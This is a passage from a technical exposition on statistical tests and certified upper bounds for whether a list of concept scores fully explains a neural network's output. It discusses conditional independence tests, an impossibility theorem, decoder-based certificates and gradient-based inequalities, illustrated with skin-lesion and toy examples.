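where Y is the response, R is the remainder and S stands for the concept scores. The analyst computes a number from the sample and rejects the null hypothesis if the number exceeds a cutoff. A rejection is evidence that the list is incomplete.

### False positives and power

A test can fail by rejecting a complete list of concepts, which is a false positive, or by not rejecting an incomplete one. The level of a test is the highest false-positive rate it allows, usually 5%. Its power is the probability of rejecting when the list is incomplete. Rejecting at random 5% of the time, regardless of the data, gives a test with a level of 5%, but its power is also only 5%.

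It is easy to test ordinary independence, meaning that the response is unrelated to the remainder. An analyst can shuffle the responses among the inputs many times and count how often the relation is at least as strong in the shuffled data as in the real data. If there is no relation, the real pairing is as likely as any shuffled one, so the false-positive rate is correct whatever the distribution.

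A conditional test would have to shuffle responses only among inputs with the same concept scores. This works if each concept is either present or absent, although ten such concepts already define 1,024 groups. Scores with many decimal places almost never match exactly. The analyst could sort the scores into bins, but three bins for each of ten scores make 59,049 cells, so most cells would be empty in a sample of 5,000 photographs. Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012) point out in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* that binning requires dramatically larger samples as the number of conditioning variables increases. The main alternatives use regression, a model of the remainder, or comparisons between neighboring inputs.

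### Correlating residuals

The simplest regression-based test is the generalized covariance measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters (2018) introduced in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. For a single-number response and one coordinate of the remainder, it works as follows:

1. Predict the coordinate from the concept scores, and let εᵢ be the prediction error (the residual) for input i.
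2. Predict the response from the concept scores, and let ξᵢ be the residual.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each input.
4. Compute T = √n · (average of εᵢξᵢ) / (standard deviation of εᵢξᵢ).

If the concepts are complete and the regressions are accurate, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a test at the 5% level rejects when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When the remainder has many coordinates, the analyst computes T for each, takes the largest absolute value and finds the cutoff by simulation.

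This test is attractive because its false-positive rate depends almost entirely on how well the two regressions predict, and they do not have to predict very well. The product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, which holds if each shrinks faster than 1/√n.

But the regressions must improve as the sample grows. Suppose they err in similar ways, so the product of their errors averages 0.01, and the products εᵢξᵢ have a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 inputs, T shifts by √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 17%. With 100,000 inputs and equally inaccurate regressions, the rate is 89%.

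The GCM can detect incompleteness only if the residuals have a nonzero average product. In the worked example, where F = A₁ + A₂²/2 and the only named concept is A₁, the average product is zero. A₁ carries no information about A₂, so the best prediction of A₂ is 0 and its residual is A₂ itself. The best prediction of F is A₁ + 1/2, which leaves the residual (A₂² − 1)/2. The average product is therefore

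E[A₂ · (A₂² − 1)/2] = (E[A₂³] − E[A₂])/2 = 0

because odd powers of a standard normal variable average zero. The same calculation for A₃ also gives zero. A test of either coordinate rejects about 5% of the time however many inputs the analyst collects, even though A₁ leaves a third of the variance unexplained.

Shah and Peters suggest adding transformed versions of the variables, as long as the analyst does not choose them using the same data. If A₂² is among them, its residual is A₂² − 1, and the average product is E[(A₂² − 1)²]/2 = 1. T then grows roughly as √n/3.7, reaching about 5 for 400 inputs. But the analyst has to think of squaring A₂, or include enough transformations to cover it.

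The GCM can also miss a property whose effects cancel when averaged over inputs, such as one that raises the output when a concept score is high and lowers it when the score is low. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) describes a weighted version of the GCM that can detect such cases by weighting inputs according to their concept scores. Weighting does not help in the worked example, because the residuals of A₂ and F are uncorrelated at every value of A₁.

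### Testing many functions at once

Both blind spots disappear if one considers enough functions. A theorem by Daudin, in the form that He and colleagues prove, says that Y ⊥ R | S holds exactly when

E[ w(S) · (f(R) − E[f(R) | S]) · (h(Y) − E[h(Y) | S]) ] = 0

for all functions f, h and w whose squares have finite averages. The GCM checks only one choice, f(R) = R, h(Y) = Y and w(S) = 1.

The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) of Zhang and colleagues uses kernels to cover a very large set of functions, as kernel dimension reduction does. In the version that He and colleagues analyze, the analyst describes each remainder by its similarities to other remainders and uses regression to subtract the part that the concept scores predict. The analyst does the same for the responses. For every pair of inputs, the analyst then multiplies the similarity of their concept scores, the similarity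 of what is left of their remainders, and the similarity of what is left of their responses. The test statistic is the average of these products.

With a suitable kernel, such as one based on the normal curve, the true value of this average is zero only if the concepts are complete. KCI can therefore detect A₂ in the worked example without the analyst having to specify a square. Its power still depends on the kernels, and its cutoff is harder to find. The analyst usually estimates the cutoff by recomputing the statistic many times with random signs attached to the inputs. This simulates the statistic's chance variation but not the effect of regression errors.

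He and colleagues show that these regressions are the only source of the difficulty. If the correct predictions from the concept scores were known, a cutoff of 32√(ln(1/α)/(n − 1)) would keep the false-positive rate below α at every sample size, for kernels with values up to 1. The test would also detect any fixed dependence given enough inputs. The cutoff is very cautious. The true value of the measure cannot exceed 1, and at the 5% level the cutoff falls below 1 only after about 3,000 inputs.

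### Replacing the remainder with artificial draws

The conditional randomization test, due to Candès and colleagues, requires a model of the remainder R given the concept scores S, but it doesn't require predicting the response Y. For each input, the analyst draws an artificial remainder R̃ from that model without looking at Y. If the concepts are complete, (Y, R, S) and (Y, R̃, S) have the same distribution, so any measured difference between the real and artificial data is due to chance.

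The analyst picks any measure of dependence and computes it on the real dataset and on, say, 99 artificial ones. If the real value is among the five largest of the 100, the test rejects at the 5% level. This level is exact for any sample size and any measure, provided the model is correct. A poor measure reduces only the test's power.

In the worked example, A₂ is standard normal regardless of A₁, so artificial values are easy to draw. The correlation between A₂² and F is about 0.58 in real data and near zero in artificial data, so the test usually rejects the null hypothesis even with a small sample. An analyst who used the correlation between A₂ and F instead would not detect the dependence.

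This approach suits networks in that learning the model of the remainder takes many activations but no labels, and activations are easy to collect. But errors in the model can cause false positives. He and colleagues cite a bound by Berrett and colleagues, under which the false-positive rate exceeds its intended level by at most the average total variation distance between the true and modeled distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The true and modeled distributions here cover the whole sample, so small errors on individual inputs add up.

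### A coefficient between 0 and 1

Besides testing for dependence, an analyst may want to know how strong it is. Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019), in *A simple measure of conditional dependence*, propose a coefficient that is 0 if the response is independent of the remainder given the concept scores, and 1 if the scores and the remainder together determine a response that the scores alone do not. For a yes-or-no answer it is

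T = 1 − E[Var(Y | R, S)] / E[Var(Y | S)]

which is the share of the variance left by the concept scores that the remainder explains. For other responses, the coefficient is a weighted average of such shares over the questions "is Y at least t?" for different thresholds t.

When a model samples "yes" or "no", the numerator of that share is the squared-error incompleteness of the model's probability. Among the photographs where dark corners raise the model's probability of melanoma from 0.6 to 0.9, half have dark corners. The incompleteness is 0.0225 and the variance of the sampled answer is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so T = 0.12. The other 88% of the variance comes from the random draw.

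To estimate T, replace each response by its rank rᵢ in the sample. Let N(i) be the input whose concept scores are closest to those of input i, and let M(i) be the closest when the remainder counts too. Then

T̂ = Σ [min(rᵢ, r_M(i)) − min(rᵢ, r_N(i))] / Σ [rᵢ − min(rᵢ, r_N(i))]

If the remainder matters, inputs matched on both the scores and the remainder tend to have more similar responses than inputs matched on the scores alone, which makes the numerator positive. *On Azadkia-Chatterjee's conditional dependence coefficient* (2021) explains that the nearest neighbor replaces a regression here. The method needs no tuning and is fast to compute. It extends an earlier coefficient by Chatterjee. *A multivariate extension of Azadkia-Chatterjee's rank coefficient* (2025) recounts that Chatterjee wanted a coefficient as simple as an ordinary correlation that would still detect every kind of dependence.

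As the number of inputs n grows, the estimate converges to T for any distribution in which the concept scores do not already determine the response. But Azadkia and Chatterjee believe that convergence can be arbitrarily slow without further assumptions. Under mild smoothness conditions, their bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/k), where k is the total number of coordinates in the scores and the remainder. They believe this is the true rate. If so, with ten concept scores and ten remaining coordinates, halving the error would take about a million (2²⁰) times as many inputs.

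For a deterministic output, the coefficient cannot measure how complete the list is. The scores and the remainder together determine F, so T is 1 whenever the list is incomplete, however small the gap. If the list is complete, both variances in the formula are zero and T is undefined.

Azadkia and Chatterjee also use the coefficient to choose variables one at a time, stopping when no remaining variable has a positive estimate. Like other methods of this kind, this one can stop too early on parity. They suggest trying several variables at each step, which would solve the problem for the parity of two bits but not of a hundred.

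### Betting against a concept's irrelevance

In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) apply conditional independence tests to concept explanations. Their main conditional test checks whether the model's output is independent of one concept's score, given the scores of all the other concepts on the list. For example, the model's output for "dog" may rise with the score for "stick" across photographs but be independent of it once the scores for "tail" and "paws" are known.

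The test is a game in which a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and wagers against the null hypothesis. In each round, the procedure does the following:

1. Take a new input, with its output and all its concept scores.
2. Draw an artificial score for concept j from a model of that score given the others.
3. Use a function learned from earlier rounds to rate how typical the real and the artificial versions are of real data. The payoff κ is the difference between the two ratings, squeezed to lie between −1 and 1.
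4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction wagered.

If the concept is irrelevant given the others, the real and artificial versions are interchangeable, so the average payoff is zero and the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 5% level, the test rejects as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Unlike in an ordinary test, the analyst can check the result after every input without raising the false-positive rate.

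The number of rounds needed for rejection also gives a rough ranking of the concepts. If each round stakes half the wealth and the payoff is always 0.2, the wealth grows by 10% per round and passes 20 after 32 rounds. With a payoff of 0.02, it takes about 300 rounds. When testing many concepts, Teneggi and Sulam raise the cutoffs to limit the expected share of false discoveries. With 20 concepts at the 5% level, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400 and the second requires 200.

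They first tried the method on data with known answers. In one experiment, they trained a network to count colored digits in images with over 99% accuracy. The number of red threes depended on the number of blue zeros only through the number of green fives. With a normal-curve kernel, the test kept false positives under control for blue zeros, but 100 images were too few to rank the other digits correctly. With a linear kernel, the test almost never found that a concept mattered, even when it did. Like the GCM's failure on A₂, this shows that a test limited to simple relations can miss real ones.

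They then tested eight image-text models on photographs of animals. For each of ten species, they tested ten attributes common in that species and ten absent from it. They ranked the attributes by rejection time and compared the top ten with the human annotations, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.57 for the conditional test, 0.65 for a simpler test that ignores the other concepts, and 0.53 for a bottleneck-style linear model. These differences are modest, given standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.14. The comparison with human annotations is also indirect, because a model may well use an attribute's absence to recognize an animal.

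As expected, the conditional test rejected less often than the simpler one, since concepts on the same list share information.

### From one concept to the whole list

A rejection in the conditional test for one concept is evidence that the other 19 are incomplete. If those 19 were sufficient, then given their scores, the output would be independent of everything else in the activation, including the twentieth concept's score. The rejection provides no information about whether all 20 together are complete, because the test doesn't examine anything outside the list.

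To test the whole list, the analyst would have to condition on all 20 scores and replace the entire remainder with an artificial one. The game would work as before, but the model that generates the artificial remainder would be much harder to build. Teneggi and Sulam model one score given the other 19, and they chose short lists partly to keep this manageable. A completeness test would have to model all the remaining coordinates of the activation given the 20 scores. The idea is plausible, because their test for individual images already samples whole activations that match given scores, using simple methods that draw on existing data.

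A deterministic head creates another complication because the bettor can run it on the artificial activation and check whether it reproduces the observed output. In the worked example with only A₁ named, the two outputs practically never match. A bettor who wins the full stake every round doubles their wealth each time and passes 20 after five rounds. If the list is complete and the model of the remainder is perfect, the outputs always match and the wealth stays at 1.

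But suppose the list is complete, containing both A₁ and A₂, and the artificial activation comes from an input whose A₁ differs by 0.01. The outputs then differ slightly in every round, so the same bettor wrongly rejects the list after five rounds. Sampling an answer from the model instead of using the exact output would make such small errors harder to exploit.

### Why no test works for every distribution

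Each method so far relies on something beyond the data, such as accurate regressions or a correct model of the remainder. Shah and Peters prove that this is unavoidable. If a test's false-positive rate is at most α for every continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis is true, then its power is at most α against *every* continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis is false. At any sample size, such a test is no better than rejecting at random with probability α.

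The proof starts with a distribution in which the response depends on the remainder given the concept score, and encodes the remainder in the score's later digits. It does this by rounding the remainder to a few digits and appending them to the score. If S = 0.52731894 and R = 0.81, the new score is 0.5273189481, which differs from the old one by less than one part in ten million. Because the rounded remainder can be read from the new score, it adds no further information, and the null hypothesis is true.

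For a fixed sample size, the analyst can make this change so small that the test almost always gives the same result on the old and new data. A test that rejects the old distribution more than 5% of the time therefore also rejects the new one more than 5% of the time, which violates its level. The full proof adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous and considers many ways of hiding the digits to handle tests with very irregular rejection rules.

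Shah and Peters show that incomplete lists can be hard to tell from complete ones even when the two are not close. Some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent distribution within the same bounded range by at least 1/24 in the probability they give some event. But the event depends on where the digits are hidden, and a test would have to cover every possible hiding place at once.

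The theorem still holds if the response and the remainder are discrete, so sampling yes-or-no answers from a model does not avoid it. Only the conditioning variable must be continuous, as concept scores usually are. Access to the head does not help either, because the head does not show how activations vary among inputs with the same scores. If all activations lay on a tightly wound curve that passed through each score only once, the score would determine the entire activation and so be complete, but a finite sample from that curve could look just like a sample from a solid cloud.

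If the concept scores take only a few values, the analyst can test within each group of examples that share the same scores. If the distribution of the remainder given the scores is known, the conditional randomization test is valid. If neither condition holds, the analyst has to assume that the response or the remainder changes smoothly with the scores.

Shah and Peters illustrate the problem with a simulation of their own test. Two variables each equal the same wavy function of a third, plus independent noise, so they are independent given the third. At sample sizes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, Shah and Peters could make the function wavy enough for the test to reject this independence too often. The regressions could no longer fit the function, so both residuals contained the same pattern and were correlated.

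### Failures in practice

Nobody expects a trained network to encode its remainder in the ninth digit of a concept score. He et al. therefore asked why popular tests also fail on ordinary data, and traced the false positives to regression errors.

He and colleagues ran KCI at the 5% level on two variables that depended on a three-dimensional conditioning variable but were independent given it. They used 200 inputs to train the regressions and 200 for testing. The test wrongly rejected conditional independence in 21% of runs when both variables depended on the same coordinate, and in 10% when they depended on different coordinates. The rate is higher in the first setting because the two regressions tend to make errors in the same places, which makes the residuals look related. There were only 100 runs, so the 10% is much weaker evidence than the 21% that the true rate is above 5%.

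The first setting resembles a completeness test on a trained network. A concept such as irregular pigmentation probably affects both the output and many of the other properties in the activation. Predictions of the output and of those properties from the pigmentation score would then tend to be wrong on the same photographs.

In another experiment, the relation between two variables changed sign repeatedly as the conditioning variable increased, and averaged zero. The GCM failed to detect the relation, and standard KCI often missed it. He et al. improved KCI by choosing how close two conditioning values must be to count as similar, using separate data to find the setting with the strongest signal relative to noise. This greatly increased KCI's power to detect the relation. But when they trained the regressions on only 200 inputs, certain settings sharply increased the false-positive rate,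 and the procedure tended to choose those settings because regression errors looked like signal. With 1,000 training inputs, the false-positive rate stayed under control.

They also repeated an experiment by Yi Zhang and colleagues that used photographs of faces to test whether a region of the face, such as the eyes, helps predict a person's age once the rest of the face is known. With a network already trained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 5%, so there was no significant evidence that any single region mattered. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. They then trained the same network from scratch. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. The photographs and the question were the same, so the apparent evidence came from the weaker regression.

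It helps somewhat to train the regressions on separate data, use more of it, and center the similarities so that some of the errors average out. A variant called SplitKCI trains separate regressions on different parts of the data, which reduces false positives but, according to He and colleagues, is far from solving the problem. Separate data alone are not enough because two regressions can oversmooth the same sharp bend even if they share no training inputs. KCI's usual cutoff remains valid only if the bias from regression errors shrinks faster than 1/n. If the regressions are fixed, collecting more test inputs eventually makes a false rejection almost certain.

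### Exact outputs and large remainders

The GCM also fails when outputs are deterministic. If the concept scores determine F, a perfect regression leaves no residual, and T becomes zero divided by zero. With an imperfect regression, the residual is entirely regression error, so T no longer reflects anything about the model. Shah and Peters exclude this case by requiring the product of the true residuals to vary. An analyst can meet that condition by sampling an answer from the model.

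The size of the remainder is a separate problem. At the cut in VGG-16 with 25,088 coordinates, ten concepts leave 25,078 others, and the GCM needs an accurate regression for each. It then uses the largest of the 25,078 resulting statistics, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 to about 4.8 if they are independent, so detecting a relevant coordinate takes roughly six times as many inputs. Kernel tests need only one similarity per pair of inputs, but a single relevant coordinate has little effect on a similarity computed from all 25,078.

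The average gradient outer product can shorten the list of coordinates to test. The analyst uses it on separate data to find the directions outside the concepts' span to which the output is most sensitive, then tests only the scores along those directions. If the output depends only on the concepts and these directions, this smaller test is enough to answer the original question. However, the test will miss any direction that doesn't show up in the gradients, which can happen with a switch-like concept.

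### What rejection and non-rejection mean

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that a list of concepts is complete. In the skin example, if all the photographs have the same concept scores, the conditional test simply compares sampled answers with and without dark corners. The probability of "melanoma" is 0.9 with dark corners and 0.6 without. With 20 photographs, half of them with dark corners, a standard test at the 5% level rejects only about a third of the time. With 100 photographs, it rejects about 95% of the time. A non-significant result from the smaller sample would be weak evidence that dark corners don't matter. As A₂ shows, even an unlimited sample would not help if the test were the wrong one.

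A rejection is ambiguous unless the analyst has checked the test's false-positive rate. One way to check it is to keep the real activations but draw artificial answers from a decoder that uses only the concept scores. The null hypothesis is then true by construction, so a test at the 5% level should reject in about 5% of such datasets. To check the power, the analyst can remove a concept known to matter and see how often the test rejects the shortened list. The false-positive check covers only patterns the decoder has learned, so it may be too optimistic if the true relation between scores and answers is more complicated.

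A test may correctly reject a list of concepts as incomplete even when what the list omits is too small to matter. Suppose that dark corners raise the probability of melanoma only from 0.600 to 0.601. With ten million sampled answers, the test rejects about 90% of the time, but few people would call the explanation misleading for omitting such a small effect. A short list is almost never exactly complete, so a good test with enough data will nearly always reject it. To show that a list is close enough to complete, the analyst must instead reject the hypothesis that its incompleteness exceeds a stated tolerance.

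## Upper bounds on what the concepts miss

To show that a list of concepts is close enough to complete, an analyst needs an upper bound on its incompleteness. A certificate consists of this bound, its assumptions, and the probability that the bound is wrong. For example, an analyst might certify with 95% confidence that the incompleteness is below 0.05, assuming that the inputs are a random sample. The simplest way to get a certificate is to measure how well a decoder predicts the model's output on new inputs. The analyst can also calculate one from the head's sensitivity to the parts of the activation that the concepts leave out.

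### Testing a decoder on fresh inputs

The expected loss of any decoder is at least as large as the incompleteness. This expected loss is an ordinary average over inputs, so the analyst can estimate it from a sample:

1. Choose a response and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the squared difference between the model's probability of "melanoma" and the decoder's prediction of it.
2. Train the decoder on one set of inputs, then freeze it.
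3. Run the model and the decoder on n fresh inputs from the same distribution, and average the loss.
4. Add a margin for sampling error.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives the margin. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls below the expected loss by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

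t = √(ln 20 / (2n))

With 10,000 fresh inputs, the margin is about 0.012. If the average loss is 0.03, the incompleteness is below 0.042 with 95% confidence. The bound holds for every input distribution and every decoder, though a poor decoder raises it. The fresh inputs need no human labels because the decoder's target is the model's own output.

The margin can be much smaller if the decoder makes no mistakes on the test inputs. Suppose the response is the model's top answer, and the loss is 1 when the decoder disagrees with it and 0 otherwise. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This is below 5% once p exceeds 3/n. After 10,000 fresh inputs without a disagreement, the analyst can certify with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

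The inputs must be fresh because a decoder can memorize the ones it trained on. A milder form of the same problem arises when an analyst tests 100 decoders on the same fresh inputs and reports the best result. Any of the 100 averages could be low by luck, so the analyst must split the 5% error probability evenly among them, which raises the margin from 0.012 to 0.019. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same correction when selecting a neuron's best-matching concept from a finite set.

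The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten concepts from a thousand. If the training data fix one decoder for each list, the analyst can search all the lists using the fresh inputs with a margin of only 0.053. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) covers infinitely many candidates by proving a bound that holds simultaneously for all linear explanations whose weights stay within a fixed limit. The required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

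The expected loss is harder to bound when the loss has no maximum. If one input in a million has a loss of a million, it adds 1 to the expected loss, but a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing such an input. The squared error of the output F in the worked example has no maximum, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. KL divergence also has no maximum, because a decoder may give almost no probability to an answer that has high probability under the model.

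For KL divergence, the analyst can fix this by mixing a small share of the uniform distribution into the decoder's probabilities. With two answers and a share of 1%, the decoder gives each answer a probability of at least 0.5%, so the loss cannot exceed log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The margin for 10,000 inputs is then 7.6 times as large, about 0.09 bits. That is as large as the incompleteness of the list that omits dark corners when they raise the probability of melanoma from 0.6 to 0.9. With a million inputs, the margin falls to 0.009 bits. Inequalities that use the measured variance of the losses give smaller margins when most losses are close to zero.

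### Reversing the null hypothesis

The certificate is also a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the incompleteness is at least δ. The analyst rejects this hypothesis if the average loss plus the margin is below δ. If the hypothesis is true, the decoder's expected loss is at least δ. A rejection then requires the sample average to be below the expected loss by more than the margin, which happens at most 5% of the time.

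The test's power depends on how far the decoder's expected loss is below δ. If the gap is g, about 6/g² fresh inputs are enough to reject the null hypothesis 95% of the time. For a gap of 0.01, that is 60,000 inputs.

This test works for every distribution, unlike any useful test of exact conditional independence. Shah and Peters's proof turns an incomplete list of concepts into a complete one by adding hidden digits. A test of completeness makes an error if it rejects this altered list. Here, the analyst would like to certify the list, but a decoder that cannot use the hidden digits has a high loss on it. The analyst then fails to certify a complete list but makes no false claim.

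If the scores are continuous and the analyst assumes nothing about the distribution, the analyst also can't establish a lower bound above zero on what the concepts miss, because of the hidden digits. Nor can the analyst establish that the concepts are exactly complete, because the margin shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero.

### Rare inputs and new distributions

A certified bound on the average disagreement rate still allows large errors on rare inputs. If a property occurs in one input in 100,000 and always flips the model's answer, omitting it from the concepts raises the disagreement rate by only 1 in 100,000. The concepts could therefore fail on every such input and still have a certified rate below 3 in 10,000. In a system that answers 100 million questions a day, that rate also allows almost 30,000 disagreements a day.

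To certify a rate below one in a million, the analyst needs three million fresh inputs without a disagreement. If the analyst can name the rare group in advance, it is easier to collect 10,000 inputs from that group alone and certify it separately, but this doesn't help with a property nobody has thought of.

The certificate also covers only the distribution that the fresh inputs came from. If no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common, the expected loss rises at most tenfold, so a bound of 0.0003 becomes 0.003. This doesn't hold if some inputs are entirely new. At the clinic where dark corners always came with a ruler, a list containing "ruler" could pass any test, but the certificate doesn't limit the decoder's errors at a clinic where dark corners occur without one.

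Such failures occur in practice. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) used dimension reduction and clustering to simplify models. The simplified versions consistently matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on tests of systematic generalization. In some cases the original generalized and the simplified version failed to, while in others the simplified version generalized better.

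*Position* (2026) recommends testing explanations on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. For the skin network, these could be photographs from clinics where dark corners and rulers occur independently. The analyst can measure the same decoder's loss on these photographs to get a new certificate for their distribution.

### Rebuilding the activation

Kůr and colleagues bound the incompleteness by how well the concept scores can rebuild the activation. A decoder D turns the scores S into an approximate activation D(S), and the original head g computes an output from it. They compare three errors, each of which is the square root of an average squared difference:

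- The completeness error is the error of the best possible prediction of F from S, or √Δ in the earlier notation.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the outputs g(A) and g(D(S)).
- The reconstruction error is the distance between the activations A and D(S).

A head has Lipschitz constant L if moving the activation by a distance r never changes the output by more than L · r. The three errors then satisfy

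completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because g(D(S)) is one way of predicting F from S, so it cannot beat the best way. For the second, the Lipschitz property gives, for each input,

|g(A) − g(D(S))| ≤ L · ‖A − D(S)‖

Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking square roots completes the proof.

The second inequality can be very loose. In the worked example, the slope of A₂²/2 grows without limit, so the head has no finite Lipschitz constant and the bound is infinite. If we keep only activations with A₂ between −3 and 3, the constant is √10, or about 3.2. If the only concept is A₁ and the decoder sets A₂ and A₃ to zero, the bound is then about 4.4, while the true completeness error is about 0.66. Part of the excess comes from A₃, which the head doesn't use. Its variance counts fully toward the reconstruction error, so increasing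 that variance can make the bound arbitrarily large without changing the output.

Kůr and colleagues measured how loose the bound is on ResNet-50, using five ways of finding concepts and lists of 5, 25 and 50 concepts. They cut the network at two late points where the rest of the head is linear apart from a constant, so they could compute L exactly. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. At both cuts, the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that have little effect on the head's output. At the earlier cut, errors at different places in the image also partly canceled when the head averaged over them.

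A factor of four or ten may be tolerable, but deeper heads can give much larger factors. The usual way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers, so twenty layers with a constant of 5 give about 10¹⁴. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of transformers during training to enforce such a bound. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of the next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴.

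These figures are for whole networks, and the head after a late cut would have a smaller constant. The true constant may also be far below the bound, since Newhouse and colleagues found that activations in their network stayed far from the worst case. But computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, according to *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), so no known method is fast for all large networks. Standard transformers have no finite constant over all possible inputs. The paper addresses this with a new architecture, which doesn't help with an existing model.

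An analyst who can run the head rarely needs L, because measuring the fidelity error directly gives a tighter bound. The Lipschitz bound is more useful when there are many responses to explain, because one reconstruction error gives a bound for every head whose constant is at most L. It also implies that if the scores rebuild the activation exactly, they are complete for every response.

### Bounding incompleteness with gradients

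A Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the activation space. Using the average slope at activations that actually occur, and only in the directions the concepts leave out, can give a much lower bound. The tool for this is the Poincaré inequality. If Z has a standard normal distribution and h is a smooth function, then

Var(h(Z)) ≤ E[‖∇h(Z)‖²]

In one dimension, a short calculation proves it. We can write h as a weighted sum c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, where h_k is the normalized Hermite polynomial of degree k. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, have variance 1 for k ≥ 1, and satisfy h_k′ = √k · h_{k−1}. Therefore

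Var(h) = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …

E[(h′)²] = c₁² + 2c₂² + 3c₃² + …

The second sum is at least as large as the first. The two are equal if h is linear, and the gap grows with the degree.

To apply this to concepts, suppose the activation is standard normal and let R be its coordinates perpendicular to all the concept vectors. Knowing the scores S does not change the distribution of R, so the inequality holds at each fixed value of S:

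Var(F | S) ≤ E[‖∇_R g‖² | S]

Here ∇_R g is the part of the gradient that lies outside the span of the concepts. Averaging over S gives

Δ ≤ E[‖∇_R g‖²] = tr((I − P)M)

where M is the average gradient outer product and P is the projection onto the concepts' span. Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, prove this for any normal distribution, with the gradients weighted by the covariance of the inputs. Their version also covers models with several outputs.

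In the worked example with only A₁ named, the bound is 1 and the true incompleteness is 0.5. The bound is twice the true value because A₂²/2 has degree 2. It shows that A₁ leaves at most two thirds of the variance unexplained, though the true fraction is one third.

Small, fast oscillations make the bound much worse. The function sin(10x) has a variance of about 0.5, but its average squared slope is about 50. Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues (2016), in *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation*, show how this can mislead an analyst who uses gradients to choose directions. Their function is

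F = 5x₁ + sin(10πx₂)

The first term contributes 25 to the variance and the second only 0.5. But the average squared slope along x₂ is 50π², or about 493 (their numerical estimate is 526), compared with 25 along x₁. An analyst keeping only one direction would pick x₂ and leave 98% of the variance unexplained. The certificate would still be true, because the bound for keeping x₂ is 25, exactly the variance left out.

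Zahm, Constantine and colleagues show that, when activations are normally distributed, the gradient bound for the directions that minimize it is never higher than the Lipschitz bound from keeping the same number of directions with the largest variance. The gradient bound also requires no decoder and shows which directions the concepts are missing.

### A gradient bound in bits

For incompleteness in bits, the corresponding tool is the logarithmic Sobolev inequality. For a standard normal Z and a smooth function h,

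E[h² ln(h² / E[h²])] ≤ 2E[‖∇h‖²]

Zahm, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Certified dimension reduction in nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems*, applied it to the problem of inferring many unknown quantities from measurements that depend mainly on a few combinations of them. Their theorem bounds the KL divergence that results from ignoring the other combinations. The same argument bounds incompleteness if the activation replaces the unknown quantities and the sampled answer replaces the measurements.

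Let p_y be the model's probability for answer y, let p̄_y be its average given S, and set h = √p_y. The gradient of √p_y is ∇p_y / (2√p_y). At a fixed value of S, the inequality becomes

E[p_y ln(p_y / p̄_y) | S] ≤ ½ E[‖∇_R p_y‖² / p_y | S]

Summing over the answers turns the left side into the expected KL divergence. Averaging over S then gives

I(Y; A | S) ≤ ½ E[Σ_y ‖∇_R p_y‖² / p_y]

in natural units, which we divide by ln 2 to get bits. As with the gradient matrix, one sampled answer per input is enough to estimate the right side. *Nonlinear Bayesian optimal experimental design using logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (2024) gives essentially this derivation for choosing informative experiments, and notes that it extends to conditional mutual information.

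When the model in the worked example answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−F)) and A₁ is the only concept, the bound is 0.107 bits and the true incompleteness is about 0.046 bits. Zahm and colleagues find a similar ratio in an example with normal distributions, where the bound is about twice the true divergence if the ignored directions have little effect.

*Sharp detection of low-dimensional structure in probability measures* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tightens the bound for standard normal distributions. If the analyst keeps the leading eigenvectors of the gradient matrix, the new bound is ½ Σ ln(1 + λᵢ) instead of ½ Σ λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the remaining eigenvalues. This lowers the bound in the worked example only from 0.107 to 0.099 bits, but the reduction is greater when the remaining eigenvalues are large. An eigenvalue of 100, for example, would contribute 2.3 nats instead of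 50.

They also use the assumption of normality to prove a lower bound. For a list of concepts, the bound is half the average squared length of E[R | Y], the mean of the remainder R among inputs with the same answer Y. In the worked example, the bound is zero because of the same symmetry that makes sliced inverse regression miss A₂.

### Two clusters

The gradient bounds rely on the activations being normally distributed, or close to it. They can fail badly when the activations form two separate clusters along a direction that the concepts leave out. A property that is either present or absent, such as dark corners, could produce such clusters.

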